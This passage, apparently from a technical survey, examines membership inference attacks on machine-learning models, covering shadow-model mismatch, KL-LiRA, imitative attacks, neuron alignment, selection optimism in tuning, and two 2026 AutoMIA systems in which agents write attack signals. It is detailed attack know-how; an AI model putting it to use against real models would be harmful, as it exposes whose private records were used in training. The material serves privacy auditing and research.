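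An auditor may also be unable to get any examples of a whole class. For example, someone checking a model for child sexual abuse images cannot legally collect such images to train shadow models. Thaker, Kale and colleagues simulated this problem with harmless pictures in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2026). They trained a target model on half of the training data, and 16 shadow models on data from the other half after removing one class from that half. They then ran offline LiRA on the missing class only, and repeated the experiment for every class in CINIC-10 and for each of the 20 broad groups of classes in CIFAR-100.

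On CIFAR-100, LiRA caught an average of 1.4% of members at an FPR of 1%, where guessing would catch 1%. An attack based on quantile regression, which needs no shadow models, caught 3.8%. On both datasets, LiRA did about as well as, and often worse than, a single confidence threshold for all records. Each CIFAR-100 group had only 500 non-members, so an FPR of 1% meant just five false alarms. That makes the result for any one group noisy, but the average over 20 groups is more reliable.

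LiRA fails here because a shadow model that has never seen a class gives that label almost no probability. LiRA compares the target's confidence with that of the OUT models, so the target looks unusually confident on every picture in the class, whether or not the picture is a member. Thaker and colleagues used the same variance for all records, so LiRA in effect ranked pictures by the target's rescaled confidence minus the OUT average. Normally, the OUT average corrects for how difficult a picture is. Here it carries almost no information about difficulty, and subtracting it mostly adds noise, which would explain why a single threshold often did better. On CINIC-10, they also tried using the gap between the model's two highest outputs as the score, which doesn't involve the missing label, and LiRA did even worse.

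Results on architecture are less consistent. Du, Li and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to test the proxy attack and their cascading attack, which retrains shadow models using the memberships it has already inferred. Both attacks worked best when the shadow models had the same architecture as the target. A mismatch between ResNet50 and VGG16, two standard image networks, made minimal difference. Performance fell notably with MobileNetV2, which the researchers attribute to that network's unusual layers, where the number of channels rises and then falls.

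Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, found a much larger loss. Their test used two networks already trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large picture collection. One was a ResNet and the other a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They froze these networks and trained only a new last layer on a small number of pictures per class. When the attacker's shadow models used a different network from the target's, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell by nearly 93%.

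The main experiments by Pradhan and colleagues concern hyperparameters (training settings). The target's owner tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of records processed per weight update) and kept the one that produced the most accurate model. The attacker didn't know which combination the owner had kept, but repeated the search on each shadow dataset and trained each shadow model with the most accurate settings for its own data. At an FPR of 0.1%, this attack, which Pradhan and colleagues call ACC-LiRA, had an average TPR only 25% of what LiRA achieved with the owner's settings.

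The attack lost three quarters of its power even though the attacker had copied the owner's search procedure. The learning rates and batch sizes that ACC-LiRA chose had no clear relationship to the target's. Probably many combinations of these settings give nearly the same accuracy but quite different confidences, and LiRA depends on the confidences.

Adding shadow models reduces a different kind of error, the roughness of LiRA's fitted curves. In tests by Du, Chen and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, LiRA was still improving substantially at 256 models. The proxy attack pools several similar records to estimate each IN curve, and its performance fell less than LiRA's when Du, Li and colleagues cut the number of shadow models from 256 to 32. If the shadow models are trained with the wrong recipe, though, adding more only gives a more precise estimate of how the wrong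 models behave. It also takes more computing time, and a 256-model LiRA run on CIFAR-10 already takes about 142 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

### Why these results are compatible

LiRA works as long as the same images are difficult for both the shadow models and the target. This apparently holds well enough for a ResNet50 and a VGG16 that both learn mainly from the same kind of image.

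Pradhan and colleagues, by contrast, froze pretrained networks and left only one layer to train, so their test changed the learned features as well as the architecture. With so few pictures per class, training that layer could do little to bring the two kinds of model closer together. The 93% loss is therefore probably specific to cases where the attacker has the wrong pretrained network, and an attacker who knows which public network the owner started from can avoid it.

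A missing class is worse than a wrong architecture because it leaves the shadow models with almost no useful information about how difficult each picture is, while badly chosen settings still leave them with some. Pradhan and colleagues compared their attacks with three that use no shadow models, including quantile regression, and even ACC-LiRA beat all three at low false-positive rates. Thaker and colleagues found the opposite when a class was missing.

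The effect of mismatched training settings also depends on the type of attack and how its success is measured. Salem and colleagues fitted one rule to all records, measured precision and recall over the whole test set, and reported that their attack was relatively insensitive to training settings. This seems to contradict Pradhan and colleagues, but a modest shift in confidence does little harm to such a rule on that measure. The same shift can ruin a test that depends on the far tail of a curve fitted to each record.

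### Matching the target's scores

Pradhan and colleagues also propose a remedy called KL-LiRA. The attacker looks for shadow model settings that produce scores like the target's, rather than settings that produce accurate models.

1. The attacker picks a few shadow datasets at random and searches for the most accurate settings on each. This gives a list of candidate settings.
2. For each candidate, the attacker trains one or more shadow models. The attacker then runs each shadow model and the target on that shadow model's dataset and fits a bell curve to each set of scores.
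3. The attacker computes how far apart the two curves are, averages this over the datasets, and keeps the candidate with the smallest average.
4. The attacker trains all the shadow models with the chosen settings and runs LiRA as usual.

The measure in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two bell curves is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2}{\sigma_S^2}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_S^2}-\ln\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_S^2}-1\right]$$

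where $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the mean and variance of the shadow model's scores, and $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T^2$ those of the target's. It is zero when the curves coincide. Suppose the target's scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. A candidate that produces an average of 4.5 and the same standard deviation has a divergence of 0.03, while one that produces an average of 7 has a divergence of 1.13.

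KL-LiRA needs only the target's output scores on data that the attacker already has, and LiRA requires those queries anyway. Its average TPR at an FPR of 0.1% nearly matched that of LiRA with the owner's settings, though in one test with a ResNet it was 12% lower. It also matched LiRA on small networks trained from scratch on MNIST. The learning rates it chose were close to the target's. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that an owner gains no privacy by keeping the settings of an ordinary model secret.

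The search requires the attacker to train more models. By their formula, the attacker trains 447 models when using 128 shadow models, 20 search trials, 16 candidates and one model for each candidate. LiRA with known settings needs 128, and ACC-LiRA needs 2,560. Pradhan and colleagues give a rougher estimate of at least 1,000 models for an attack that would use 256 shadow models.

KL-LiRA gets weaker as the number of unknown settings grows. When the attacker also had to guess the number of passes through the data, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell considerably. The reported drop is "0.62× lower", which could mean a loss of either 38% or 62%. Matching the scores can't make up for using the wrong pretrained network. In that test, KL-LiRA still caught 75% more members than ACC-LiRA, but both lost most of their power. Against models trained with differential privacy at ε = 8, KL-LiRA did somewhat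 worse than LiRA with known settings.

Another problem arises when the attacker's data don't overlap with the target's. The published procedure compares each shadow model's scores with the target's on the records the shadow model trained on. In the experiments, the shadow datasets and the target's training set each contained about half of one pool, so the target had also trained on roughly half of the records in each comparison. With separate data, the procedure would compare the shadow models' scores on members with the target's scores on non-members. The closest match would then tend to come from settings that overfit too little. Scoring both models on records that neither has trained on should avoid this bias. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested separate data.

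### Training shadow models to imitate the target

KL-LiRA uses the target's outputs to choose the shadow models' training settings, while the imitative membership inference attack (IMIA), developed by Du, Chen and colleagues, trains the shadow models on those outputs. IMIA is related to distillation, in which a developer trains one model to reproduce another's outputs.

Each imitative OUT model begins with ordinary training on the attacker's data, for 50 to 80 passes. The attacker then switches to a loss that penalises differences from the target's outputs:

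$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{c} w_i\big(\log f_{\text{imit}}(x)_i-\log f_{\text{target}}(x)_i\big)^2$$

Here $c$ is the number of classes, and $f(x)_i$ is the probability a model assigns to class $i$. The weights $w_i$ are larger for the correct class and for the wrong class with the highest probability under the target, because the attack's membership score is the difference between the log probabilities of these two classes. With ten classes, these two each get a weight of about 0.26, and the others get about 0.06 each.

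If the attacker's data don't include the records under test, these models show how something like the target behaves on records it hasn't seen. For the other side of the comparison, the attacker selects the 100 records per class on which the target has the lowest loss and trains on them in the ordinary way for 20 more passes. The resulting IN models' scores on these records stand in for the scores the target would give to members of the same class. The final membership score is

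$$\Lambda=(s-\bar{s}_{\text{out}})^2-(s-\bar{s}_{\text{in}})^2$$

where $s$ is the target's score on the record, and $\bar{s}_{\text{out}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{in}}$ are the averages from the two sets of models. A positive value means that the target's score is closer to the IN average. Because there is no spread to estimate, ten imitative models are enough.

The results below are at an FPR of 0.1%, for an attacker who cannot train on the records under test. The last three rows use IMIA's scoring rule but train the models differently, which isolates the effect of imitation.

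| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA, 256 ordinary shadow models | 0.34% | 0.94% |
| Proxy attack, 256 ordinary shadow models | 0.77% | 1.84% |
| IMIA's scoring rule, ordinary shadow models | 0.69% | 1.46% |
| IMIA's scoring rule, standard distillation | 1.09% | 2.46% |
| IMIA | 1.86% | 3.42% |

Under the same scoring rule, shadow models that imitate the target identify more than twice as many members as ordinary shadow models. IMIA also takes less computing time than the proxy attack, at 6.7 hours on CIFAR-10 compared with 143 hours. Imitation improves detection less when the attacker can train on the records being tested. In that setting, IMIA identified 19.8% of members on CIFAR-100, compared with 18.0% for LiRA.

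Du and colleagues also checked how well the imitative and shadow models mimic the target. They took the target's score on each record, subtracted the average score from the imitative or shadow models, and divided by the standard deviation of those models' scores. If the models behave like the target, the results should have a standard deviation of about 1. For CIFAR-100 members, the standard deviation was 1.02 with imitative models and 2.82 with ordinary shadow models.

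The second figure is surprisingly high. If the target is just another model trained by the same recipe, ordinary shadow models should also give a value close to 1. An unnoticed difference between the target and the shadow models, or a poor fit of the bell curves, may have weakened the ordinary attacks. If so, imitation would help less when the attacker really knows the recipe, and more when the attacker doesn't. In either case, an attacker can run the same check on fresh records that are certainly not in the target's training set. A standard deviation far from 1 is a sign of mismatch, and the attacker can see it before any membership answers are available.

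IMIA works best with the target's full output probabilities. When the imitative models could learn only from the target's predicted labels, the TPR on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.42% to 2.03%, still higher than with ordinary shadow models. The method has only been shown to work on classifiers. It also fails when the target's outputs contain little membership information. When the owner trained the CIFAR-10 target with the clipping and a small amount of the noise used for differential privacy, IMIA's TPR dropped to 0.32%, but the target's accuracy also fell from 90% to 50%.

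It is also unclear how much the IN models imitate the target. In the published algorithm, they start from a copy saved before the switch to the imitation loss, so the target influences them only through the choice of records. Elsewhere, the paper describes them as a continuation of the imitative OUT models. It makes sense to try both versions when reproducing the attack.

The cascading attack of Du, Li and colleagues imitates the target's training set instead of its outputs. The attacker first runs an attack such as LiRA to find the records that seem most certain to be members or non-members, then trains new shadow models that all include the likely members and exclude the likely non-members. The attacker repeats this up to ten times, and each round should bring the shadow training sets closer to the target's. This raised LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 37.6% to 45.4% on CIFAR-100 and from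 8.5% to 9.7% on CIFAR-10. The attacker has to know the records under test before training, and the CIFAR-10 attack took 35 hours instead of 6 on eight A100 processors. The first round also has to be right about some records. Against models trained with strong noise, the membership of few records is certain enough to use, and the gain almost disappears.

### Aligning neurons for attacks that use the weights

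An attacker who has the target's weights faces a form of mismatch that doesn't affect the outputs at all. The neurons in a layer have no natural order. Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights and $\sigma$ is applied to each neuron separately. If $P$ is a matrix that shuffles the neurons, then

$$W_2P^{\top}\,\sigma(PW_1x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

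Reordering a network's hidden neurons along with their connections leaves its outputs unchanged, but what neuron 17 used to compute may now be in neuron 342. Suppose an attacker fits a classifier to the shadow models' internal activations (the values their neurons produce) and it learns that high activation in neuron 17 suggests membership. Neuron 17 in the target probably does something else, even if the shadow models match the target perfectly in data, architecture and settings.

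Cretu, Jones and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* that shadow models are misaligned with the target mainly because they start training from different random weights. To correct this, they adapted techniques for merging separately trained networks. The attacker matches each neuron in a shadow model to the most similar one in the target, then reorders the neurons within each shadow model layer to match the target's order. This greatly improved attacks based on activations but helped attacks based on gradients less often.

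To align shadow models with the target, the attacker needs the target's weights, and the shadow models must have the same layers as the target so that neurons can be paired one to one. Alignment can't match neurons where the two networks have learned different features. Some attacks don't need alignment because they use measurements that don't depend on neuron order, such as the overall size of a gradient, which Suri used in MICO. If the owner fine-tuned a public network, the attacker can start the shadow models from the same public weights, which should prevent most of the misalignment.

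### Imitation or variety

Héliou and colleagues, who had called their shadow models "bad witnesses", planned to make the set more varied instead of imitating the target. Imitation depends on learning enough about the target from its outputs, and a varied set offers some protection when the attacker can't. Building a varied set requires nothing from the target, so the attacker can prepare the attack before getting access and use the same shadow models against several targets.

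The benefit of varying the shadow models' training recipes probably depends on the attack. If the attacker fits one general rule to all records, the variety discourages rules that work for only one recipe. The resulting rule may do slightly worse on each recipe it was fitted on but better on an unknown one. The attacker can test this by fitting the rule on all but one recipe and measuring how much the score drops on the one left out.

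LiRA is less suited to shadow models trained with varied recipes, because differences between recipes widen its IN and OUT curves. Suppose a record's OUT scores average 2 and its IN scores average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the target's score is 4. The likelihood ratio is then 7.4, which is fairly strong evidence of membership. If mixing recipes doubles both standard deviations, the ratio falls to 1.6, which is weak evidence.

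ACC-LiRA was an unintended test of this, because each of its shadow models had its own settings. Pradhan and colleagues found that its curves were much wider than those of LiRA and KL-LiRA, and they suspect the mixed settings were the reason. If they are right, variety can remove most of the power of an attack like LiRA at low false-positive rates. But the settings also differed from the target's, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixing settings from the effect of choosing the wrong ones.

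An attacker can combine the two approaches by training several shadow models under each of a number of recipes and fitting separate curves for each recipe. If $p_k(s\mid\text{in})$ and $p_k(s\mid\text{out})$ are the heights of the curves for recipe $k$ at the target's score $s$, the combined ratio is

$$\Lambda=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,p_k(s\mid\text{in})}{\sum_k w_k\,p_k(s\mid\text{out})}$$

The weight $w_k$ reflects how closely the unlabelled scores from recipe $k$ match the target's. KL-LiRA is the special case in which the best match gets all the weight. Equal weights give a varied set without mixing the recipes into one wide curve. The drawback is the compute needed to train enough shadow models to fit separate curves for every recipe. If no recipe resembles the target, the weights only favour the least bad one.

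## Tuning and choosing the attack

After training a set of shadow models, the attacker still has to decide which attack to run on the target. LiRA alone requires choosing a score (the rescaled confidence or the hinge loss), a variance (one per record or one shared by all), and a set of altered copies to query. With five possible sets of copies, there are 20 variants, and ten ways of treating outliers would make 200. The attacker can run all 200 on shadow models with known answers and keep the one that scores highest, but that score will overstate how well the attack does on other models. This overstatement, called selection optimism, occurs even when the other models are trained by exactly the same recipe.

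### Why the best of 200 variants looks too good

Suppose that all 200 variants are equally good, with an AUC of 0.55 averaged over many models. Each variant's AUC varies between shadow models with a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant on a single validation model will score about 0.55 + 2.75 × 0.03 = 0.63. On new models, it will average 0.55. If the attacker averages each variant's AUC over ten validation models, the standard deviation falls to 0.03/√10, or about 0.0095, and the top score falls to about 0.58.

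This assumes that the variants' errors are independent, which they rarely are. If one shadow model happens to overfit more than usual, almost every variant will do better on it. That shared luck gives no variant a lead over the others, so it adds nothing to selection optimism. Only the part of the error that differs between variants does. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected best score is

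$$\mu + c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

where $\mu$ is the true AUC, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between shadow models, $M$ the number of validation models, and $c_k$ the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal draws. A correlation of 0.8 cuts selection optimism by more than half:

| Errors across variants | One validation model | Ten validation models |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
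| Correlation of 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Selection optimism grows slowly with the number of variants tried. The factor $c_k$ is 1.87 for 20 variants, 2.75 for 200 and about 3.4 for 2,000, so trying a hundred times as many variants less than doubles the optimism. Halving the optimism takes four times as many validation models.

A standard deviation of 0.03 may be too high. Across the 256 targets of Jebreel and Sánchez, the AUC of online LiRA had a standard deviation of only 0.013 on well-protected CIFAR-10 models. With that spread, the best of 200 equally good variants with independent errors would score about 0.04 too high on one model. The true-positive rate at an FPR of 0.1% is much less stable relative to its average. In the same experiment, it averaged 2.7% with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so the best of 200 such variants would appear to catch about 4.6% of members on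 one validation model.

Choosing an attack by its AUC avoids that noise but may lead the attacker to pick the wrong one. Carlini and colleagues tried LiRA with several scores and found that the AUCs were all between 68% and 72%, while the true-positive rates at low false-positive rates differed by orders of magnitude. An attacker who cares about confident claims has to choose by true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, and train more validation models to reduce the noise.

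Real variants also differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. Suppose the variants' true AUCs have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the errors are independent as before. With one validation model, the winner's measured AUC is about 0.65 and its true AUC is about 0.58. With ten, the measured AUC is about 0.61 and the true AUC is about 0.60. Using more validation models therefore reduces the overestimate and helps the attacker choose a better attack.

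### Why more records don't help much

A validation model may provide thousands of scored records, but they all share that model's quirks. If the model memorised its ship pictures especially well, for example, an attack variant that gives extra weight to ships will do well on it. Scoring another 5,000 of its ship pictures would reflect the same quirk, so it wouldn't show whether the variant works on other models.

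The variance of an average AUC over $M$ models has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{s^2}{n}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation caused by differences between models, and $s^2/n$ is the sampling variance from using $n$ records per model. More records shrink only the second part. If $\tau$ is 0.03 and half the records are members, the standard deviations are roughly as follows:

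| Validation data | Standard deviation of the AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 model, 1,600 records | 0.033 |
| 1 model, 50,000 records | 0.030 |
| 10 models, 1,600 records each | 0.011 |

Thales checked its per-picture regressions on 1,600 pictures but on only one held-back model, so for this purpose its sample size was one.

### Splitting by model

To get an honest score, the attacker has to keep whole models apart at each stage.

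1. **Split by model.** Before fitting anything, the attacker assigns each shadow model to tuning or to the final test. All the records that a model has scored go with it. A random split of the pooled records would put every model's quirks on both sides.
2. **Leave one model out.** Within the tuning group, the attacker fits each variant on all models but one, scores it on the remaining one, and repeats this until every model has had its turn. The average uses every tuning model for validation without ever scoring a variant on a model it was fitted to.
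3. **Nest the tuning inside the validation.** The best of 200 leave-one-out averages is still the best of 200. To correct for this, the attacker sets one model aside, runs the whole search on the others (with its own leave-one-out rounds), and scores only the winner on the model set aside. Repeating this for each model and averaging the results shows how well this way of choosing an attack works.
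4. **Open a last set of fresh shadow models once.** The attacker runs the search a final time on all the tuning models, freezes the winner, and scores it on models that played no part in the search.

The second step is easy to get wrong with LiRA, because fitting includes estimating its IN and OUT curves. Suppose five of ten shadow models trained on a given record. If the validation model is one of those five and stays in the calculation, it pulls the IN average a fifth of the way towards its own score. The record then looks more like a member than it should. The attacker has to recompute the curves without the validation model each time.

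With ten models and 200 variants, nesting requires 10 × 9 × 200 = 18,000 fits. This is usually practical because the attacker trains the shadow models only once and can reuse their saved outputs. If the search picks a different winner almost every time, the choice depends mostly on luck. But nesting only works for a search that the attacker can rerun from scratch. A person who has seen all ten models can't redo the choice as if one were unseen, so the last set matters most when people choose the attack by hand.

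That last set need not take long to train. Carlini and colleagues could train a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so ten would take an hour. If the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.03 across models, ten models give a standard error of about 0.01, which is enough to detect selection optimism of 0.05 but not of 0.01. An attacker who uses the result to improve the attack has turned the last set into another tuning set and needs a new one for the final test.

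When comparing two variants, the attacker should subtract their scores on each model before averaging, because this cancels the chance variation they share. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.019 on one model, and the mean difference over ten models has a standard error of 0.006. A lead of 0.01 could easily be chance, so the attacker may as well keep the simpler variant.

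### Using the same validation models again and again

The example of 200 variants assumed a fixed list, but most attackers look at the scores, think of an improvement and try again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that correcting for many tests is easy if the list is independent of the validation data, but that the usual corrections fail once each new idea depends on earlier results.

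Adaptive reuse can inflate a score far more than picking a maximum. If 200 sets of answers for the 1,600 aircraft pictures were all produced by tossing a coin, the best set would score about 53% by luck. Someone who saw every score could reverse each set that scored below 50%, which would raise the average score to about 51%, and then take a majority vote of all 200 sets. The vote would score about 61% on these pictures, although its only information about membership would come from the scores. Blum and Hardt describe a similar attack on contest leaderboards in *The Ladder* (2015).

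Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, a validation set that the analyst can query only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The attacker would keep two groups of shadow models, one to tune on freely and a hidden one to query only through Thresholdout. For each attack variant, the algorithm compares the average AUC in the two groups. If the averages are close, the attacker learns only that. If the tuning group's average is much higher, the attacker receives the hidden group's average with random noise added. (The paper's introduction says the noisy average comes from the training set, which must be a slip, since the analyst already has that set.) The method borrows from differential privacy, treating the validation samples as the protected records. If no answer depends much on any one sample, the analyst can't overfit to it.

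The number of queries that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows at most with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), a later proposal for the same problem, treats this limit on overfitting as a weakness. The limit is severe for shadow models because the guarantee requires independent samples, so the size of the hidden set is the number of models rather than records. With ten models, the square is only 100, before any constants. Thresholdout's noise is an even bigger problem. An AUC can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so replacing one of ten models could change the average by up to 0.1. Noise large enough to hide such a change would also hide the differences of a few hundredths that the attacker wants to measure.

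Blum and Hardt's Ladder was designed for leaderboards and reveals less. An entry gets a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin. Otherwise the board repeats the old best score, and the entrant learns only that the attempt was not a clear improvement. The coin-toss trick fails because hardly any of the 200 sets get their own score. However, the guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of samples. For 200 entries and ten models, the bound is about 0.9, ignoring constants, which is too loose to be useful for an AUC.

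Neither guarantee is useful with ten validation models, but the principle behind them still is. Dwork and colleagues show that limiting the information an analyst extracts from the validation data limits overfitting to it. If an attacker runs only five yes-or-no tests on the validation models, such as whether the AUC is above 0.6, there are at most 32 possible sequences of results. With no other access to those models, the search can end in at most 32 different attacks, so the final score can't be more optimistic than the best of 32 fixed variants. An attacker who changes attack only when the paired improvement exceeds two standard errors will also adopt fewer changes that improved the score by chance.

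Training new shadow models is usually simpler, though, than rationing access to old ones. A reusable holdout makes more sense for data that nobody can replace, such as the hidden development models behind the MIDST scoreboard.

### The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

Despite these warnings, the evidence suggests that years of testing on the same data have not badly distorted machine-learning research. In the study by Recht and colleagues, classifiers kept nearly the same ranking on new test sets, and a gain of one percentage point on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the figure was about 1.7 points. If researchers had been fitting their classifiers to the old test pictures, later gains should have shrunk on the new ones.

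*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle contests. Kaggle shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data during a contest and ranks them on another part at the end. Comparing the two scores isolates selection optimism better than the ImageNet comparison does, because both parts usually come from the same source. The paper found little sign of substantial overfitting.

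These results are reassuring about large test sets. ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 pictures, so for a classifier with 75% accuracy, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good classifiers with independent errors would then score only about half a point above its true accuracy. The same calculation for ten shadow models gave 2.6 points of AUC. The classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested also differed in accuracy by more than 20 points, so luck could have changed their order only slightly. Classifiers also tend to make mistakes on the same pictures, which further reduces the overestimate from picking the best one.

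Choosing an attack on shadow models also adds little optimism when there are enough models and the variants are similar. With 200 variants whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.03, keeping selection optimism below 0.01 takes about 14 validation models if the errors have a correlation of 0.8 across variants, and about 68 if they are independent. The MIDST results fit this, since the winners chose their settings on ten models and their scores did not drop on the final ones. An attacker with one to five validation models, or with a list of very different attacks, should expect a noticeable drop.

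### Attacks with few fitted numbers and learned classifiers

The attacker can also reduce selection optimism by using an attack that can adapt less to the tuning models. LiRA is one such attack, because only a few of its choices depend on attack scores, such as which score to use. It does estimate two means and two variances per record, or 200,000 numbers for 50,000 records, but nobody chooses these numbers to make the attack succeed on a validation model. They describe how a record behaves, and errors in them mostly add noise, which weakens the attack on the tuning models and the target alike.

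Training a learned classifier, by contrast, adjusts all its weights to separate members from non-members on the shadow models. Twenty shadow models with 10,000 records each provide 200,000 labelled examples, but anything that varies only from model to model, such as how strongly a model overfits, takes just 20 values. A flexible classifier can learn a separate rule for each of those values, which leaves it with no learned rule for a target model whose value is different.

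Even with many shadow models, a learned classifier can be less accurate than a single loss cut-off. Carlini and colleagues gave the attack of Shokri and colleagues 256 shadow models on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 78.0% for flagging records with low loss, which needs no shadow models to score records, and 82.6% for LiRA. At an FPR of 0.1%, the learned classifier identified 1.6% of members and LiRA identified 27.6%. Much of LiRA's advantage comes from adjusting for each record's difficulty, so the gap between the two doesn't measure how much the classifier overfit.

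Even LiRA has to be simplified when shadow models are scarce. Gupta and Gulati did this in MICO by sharing variance estimates between records. Carlini and colleagues found that sharing helps with fewer than 64 shadow models. With 1,024, separate variances work slightly better, identifying 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 7.9% for shared variances.

Learned classifiers can still be the right choice where no good formula exists, as the MIDST winners' neural network showed, but the winners had shadow models that matched the hidden ones. Where the match is less certain, it may help to express each measurement relative to the other records scored by the same model, for instance as a rank. This removes much of the difference between models, and the attacker can do it on the target without knowing which records are members. It could also remove useful information, so it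 is worth testing by leaving out one model at a time.

### Two systems called AutoMIA

Language models can now write and test attack variants much faster than people can, which makes selection optimism a more pressing problem. Two unrelated groups published systems called AutoMIA in 2026, one at Emory University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the other at the National University of Singapore. In both systems, language-model agents propose a membership signal, write code for it, check its score and try again.

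The Emory and Oak Ridge system, described in *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026), raised AUC by up to 0.18. Its main targets were language models that return only text. The attacker gives the model the first 70% of a document, collects 100 continuations and compares them with the real ending. The existing attack, designed by people, measures how many short word sequences from the real ending appear in a continuation. The system's agents could try up to 100 designs for each combination of model and dataset.

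Tran and colleagues split the labelled records in half. The agents received scores on one half, and the researchers reported the winning attack's score on the other, so the search could not improve the reported score by fitting particular records. But both halves came from the same target model, and the agents' feedback depended on knowing which records were members, which an outsider would not know. Across the six combinations of text-only model and dataset, the gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. The largest, from 0.547 to 0.730, was for Pythia 1.4B on scientific papers from ArXiv.

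Tran and colleagues ran one test on a model not used in the search. They took attacks developed on Pythia 1.4B with program code from GitHub and applied them to OPT 7B. They also trained a classifier on the same word-sequence measurements that the human-designed attack uses.

| Attack | AUC on Pythia 1.4B | AUC on OPT 7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed score | 0.664 | 0.620 | −0.044 |
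| Learned classifier | 0.630 | 0.578 | −0.052 |
| AutoMIA's signal | 0.750 | 0.693 | −0.057 |

All three attacks lost about the same amount, and AutoMIA's signal lost the most, so these numbers don't support Tran and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier transfers poorly while the other two remain comparatively stable. Nobody tuned the human-designed score on Pythia, so its drop of 0.044 suggests that OPT is harder to attack. Tuning on the wrong model would then explain about 0.01 of the loss for each of the other two. The classifier's weakness is that it did worse than the others on both models. In a separate test on different texts, its AUC was the highest of the three at the shortest text length, second at the middle length and lowest at the longest.

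When the agents searched on OPT itself, their best signal for GitHub code reached only 0.652, while the signal transferred from Pythia reached 0.693. Knowing the target's answers therefore helped less than ordinary luck in the search. The system also makes luck more important, because one of its agents rejects ideas that resemble earlier ones. Varied ideas help discovery, but their errors are probably less correlated, which increases selection optimism.

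It is also doubtful that all the gains come from detecting membership. One signal that the agents found for OPT on ArXiv papers rises when the model fails to reproduce rare words. For each position where a continuation has the wrong word, it adds the length of the real ending divided by the number of times the correct word occurs in that ending. It then takes the highest total among the 70 closest continuations. If one of them is wrong at every position, which is likely for a long passage, the total is the ending's length times its number of distinct words, regardless of the model's output. The signal can then separate members from non-members only if their endings differ in length or number of distinct words.

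Public information about OPT supports the same conclusion. The test records come from MIMIR, a benchmark based on the Pile, a public text collection. Meta's 2022 description of OPT lists the parts of the Pile used in training, and ArXiv, GitHub and PubMed are not among them. If OPT never trained on those parts, its results on all three datasets, including the transfer test above, reflect differences between the texts. Tran and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in the experiments on models that process pictures. A classifier given only the pictures, with no access to the target model, separated members from non-members better than any of the attacks, with an AUC of 0.944 on one dataset and 0.796 on the other.

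Shadow models protect against this kind of shortcut. If the attacker assigns records to training sets at random, each record is a member for some models and a non-member for others. A signal that depends only on the record then has an average AUC of 0.5, so it can't rank first in the search.

*AutoMIA* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore system, which attacks models that combine pictures and text and has access to their output probabilities. After each round, the agents receive a score weighted 60% on AUC, 30% on accuracy and 10% on TPR at an FPR of 5%. As in the other system, this score comes from labelled records of the target itself. The paper describes no separate test records for its main results, so those figures probably include selection optimism.

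In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues let the agents search on half the records, then scored the five best signals on the other half. The average AUC fell from 0.785 to 0.722, and one signal fell from 0.773 to 0.663. Both halves used the same model, so the average drop of about 0.06 doesn't include what the signals might lose on a different model.

Liu and colleagues also reran the comparison on the language model OLMo, with 500 members and 500 non-members drawn from the same source to remove obvious differences between the texts. The best AutoMIA signal had an AUC of 0.723, compared with 0.716 for the best existing method. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.016, and the agents had many attempts, so a lead of 0.007 is weak evidence of improvement.

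The gain of 0.18 therefore shows that an automated search can help an auditor who already knows some of a target's training records better separate its other members from non-members, though perhaps partly by exploiting differences between the texts. It doesn't show that a signal tuned on shadow models would keep its advantage on a hidden target. To test that, the researchers would have to give the agents feedback only from shadow models and choose the final signal before running it on new models.

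## Setting the threshold and predicting the result on one target

An attacker who has no membership labels for the target usually chooses the cut-off that gives the desired false-positive rate on the shadow models, and calls every record that scores above it a member. If all the scores are shifted slightly upward on the target, the attack's AUC doesn't change, but more non-members are wrongly called members.

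### How a small shift changes the result

Suppose non-members' scores on the shadow models follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 2.33 then gives an FPR of 1%. If the target's non-members score 0.3 higher on average, the same cut-off is only 2.03 standard deviations above their mean, and the FPR is 2.1%. If they score 0.3 lower, the FPR is 0.4%.

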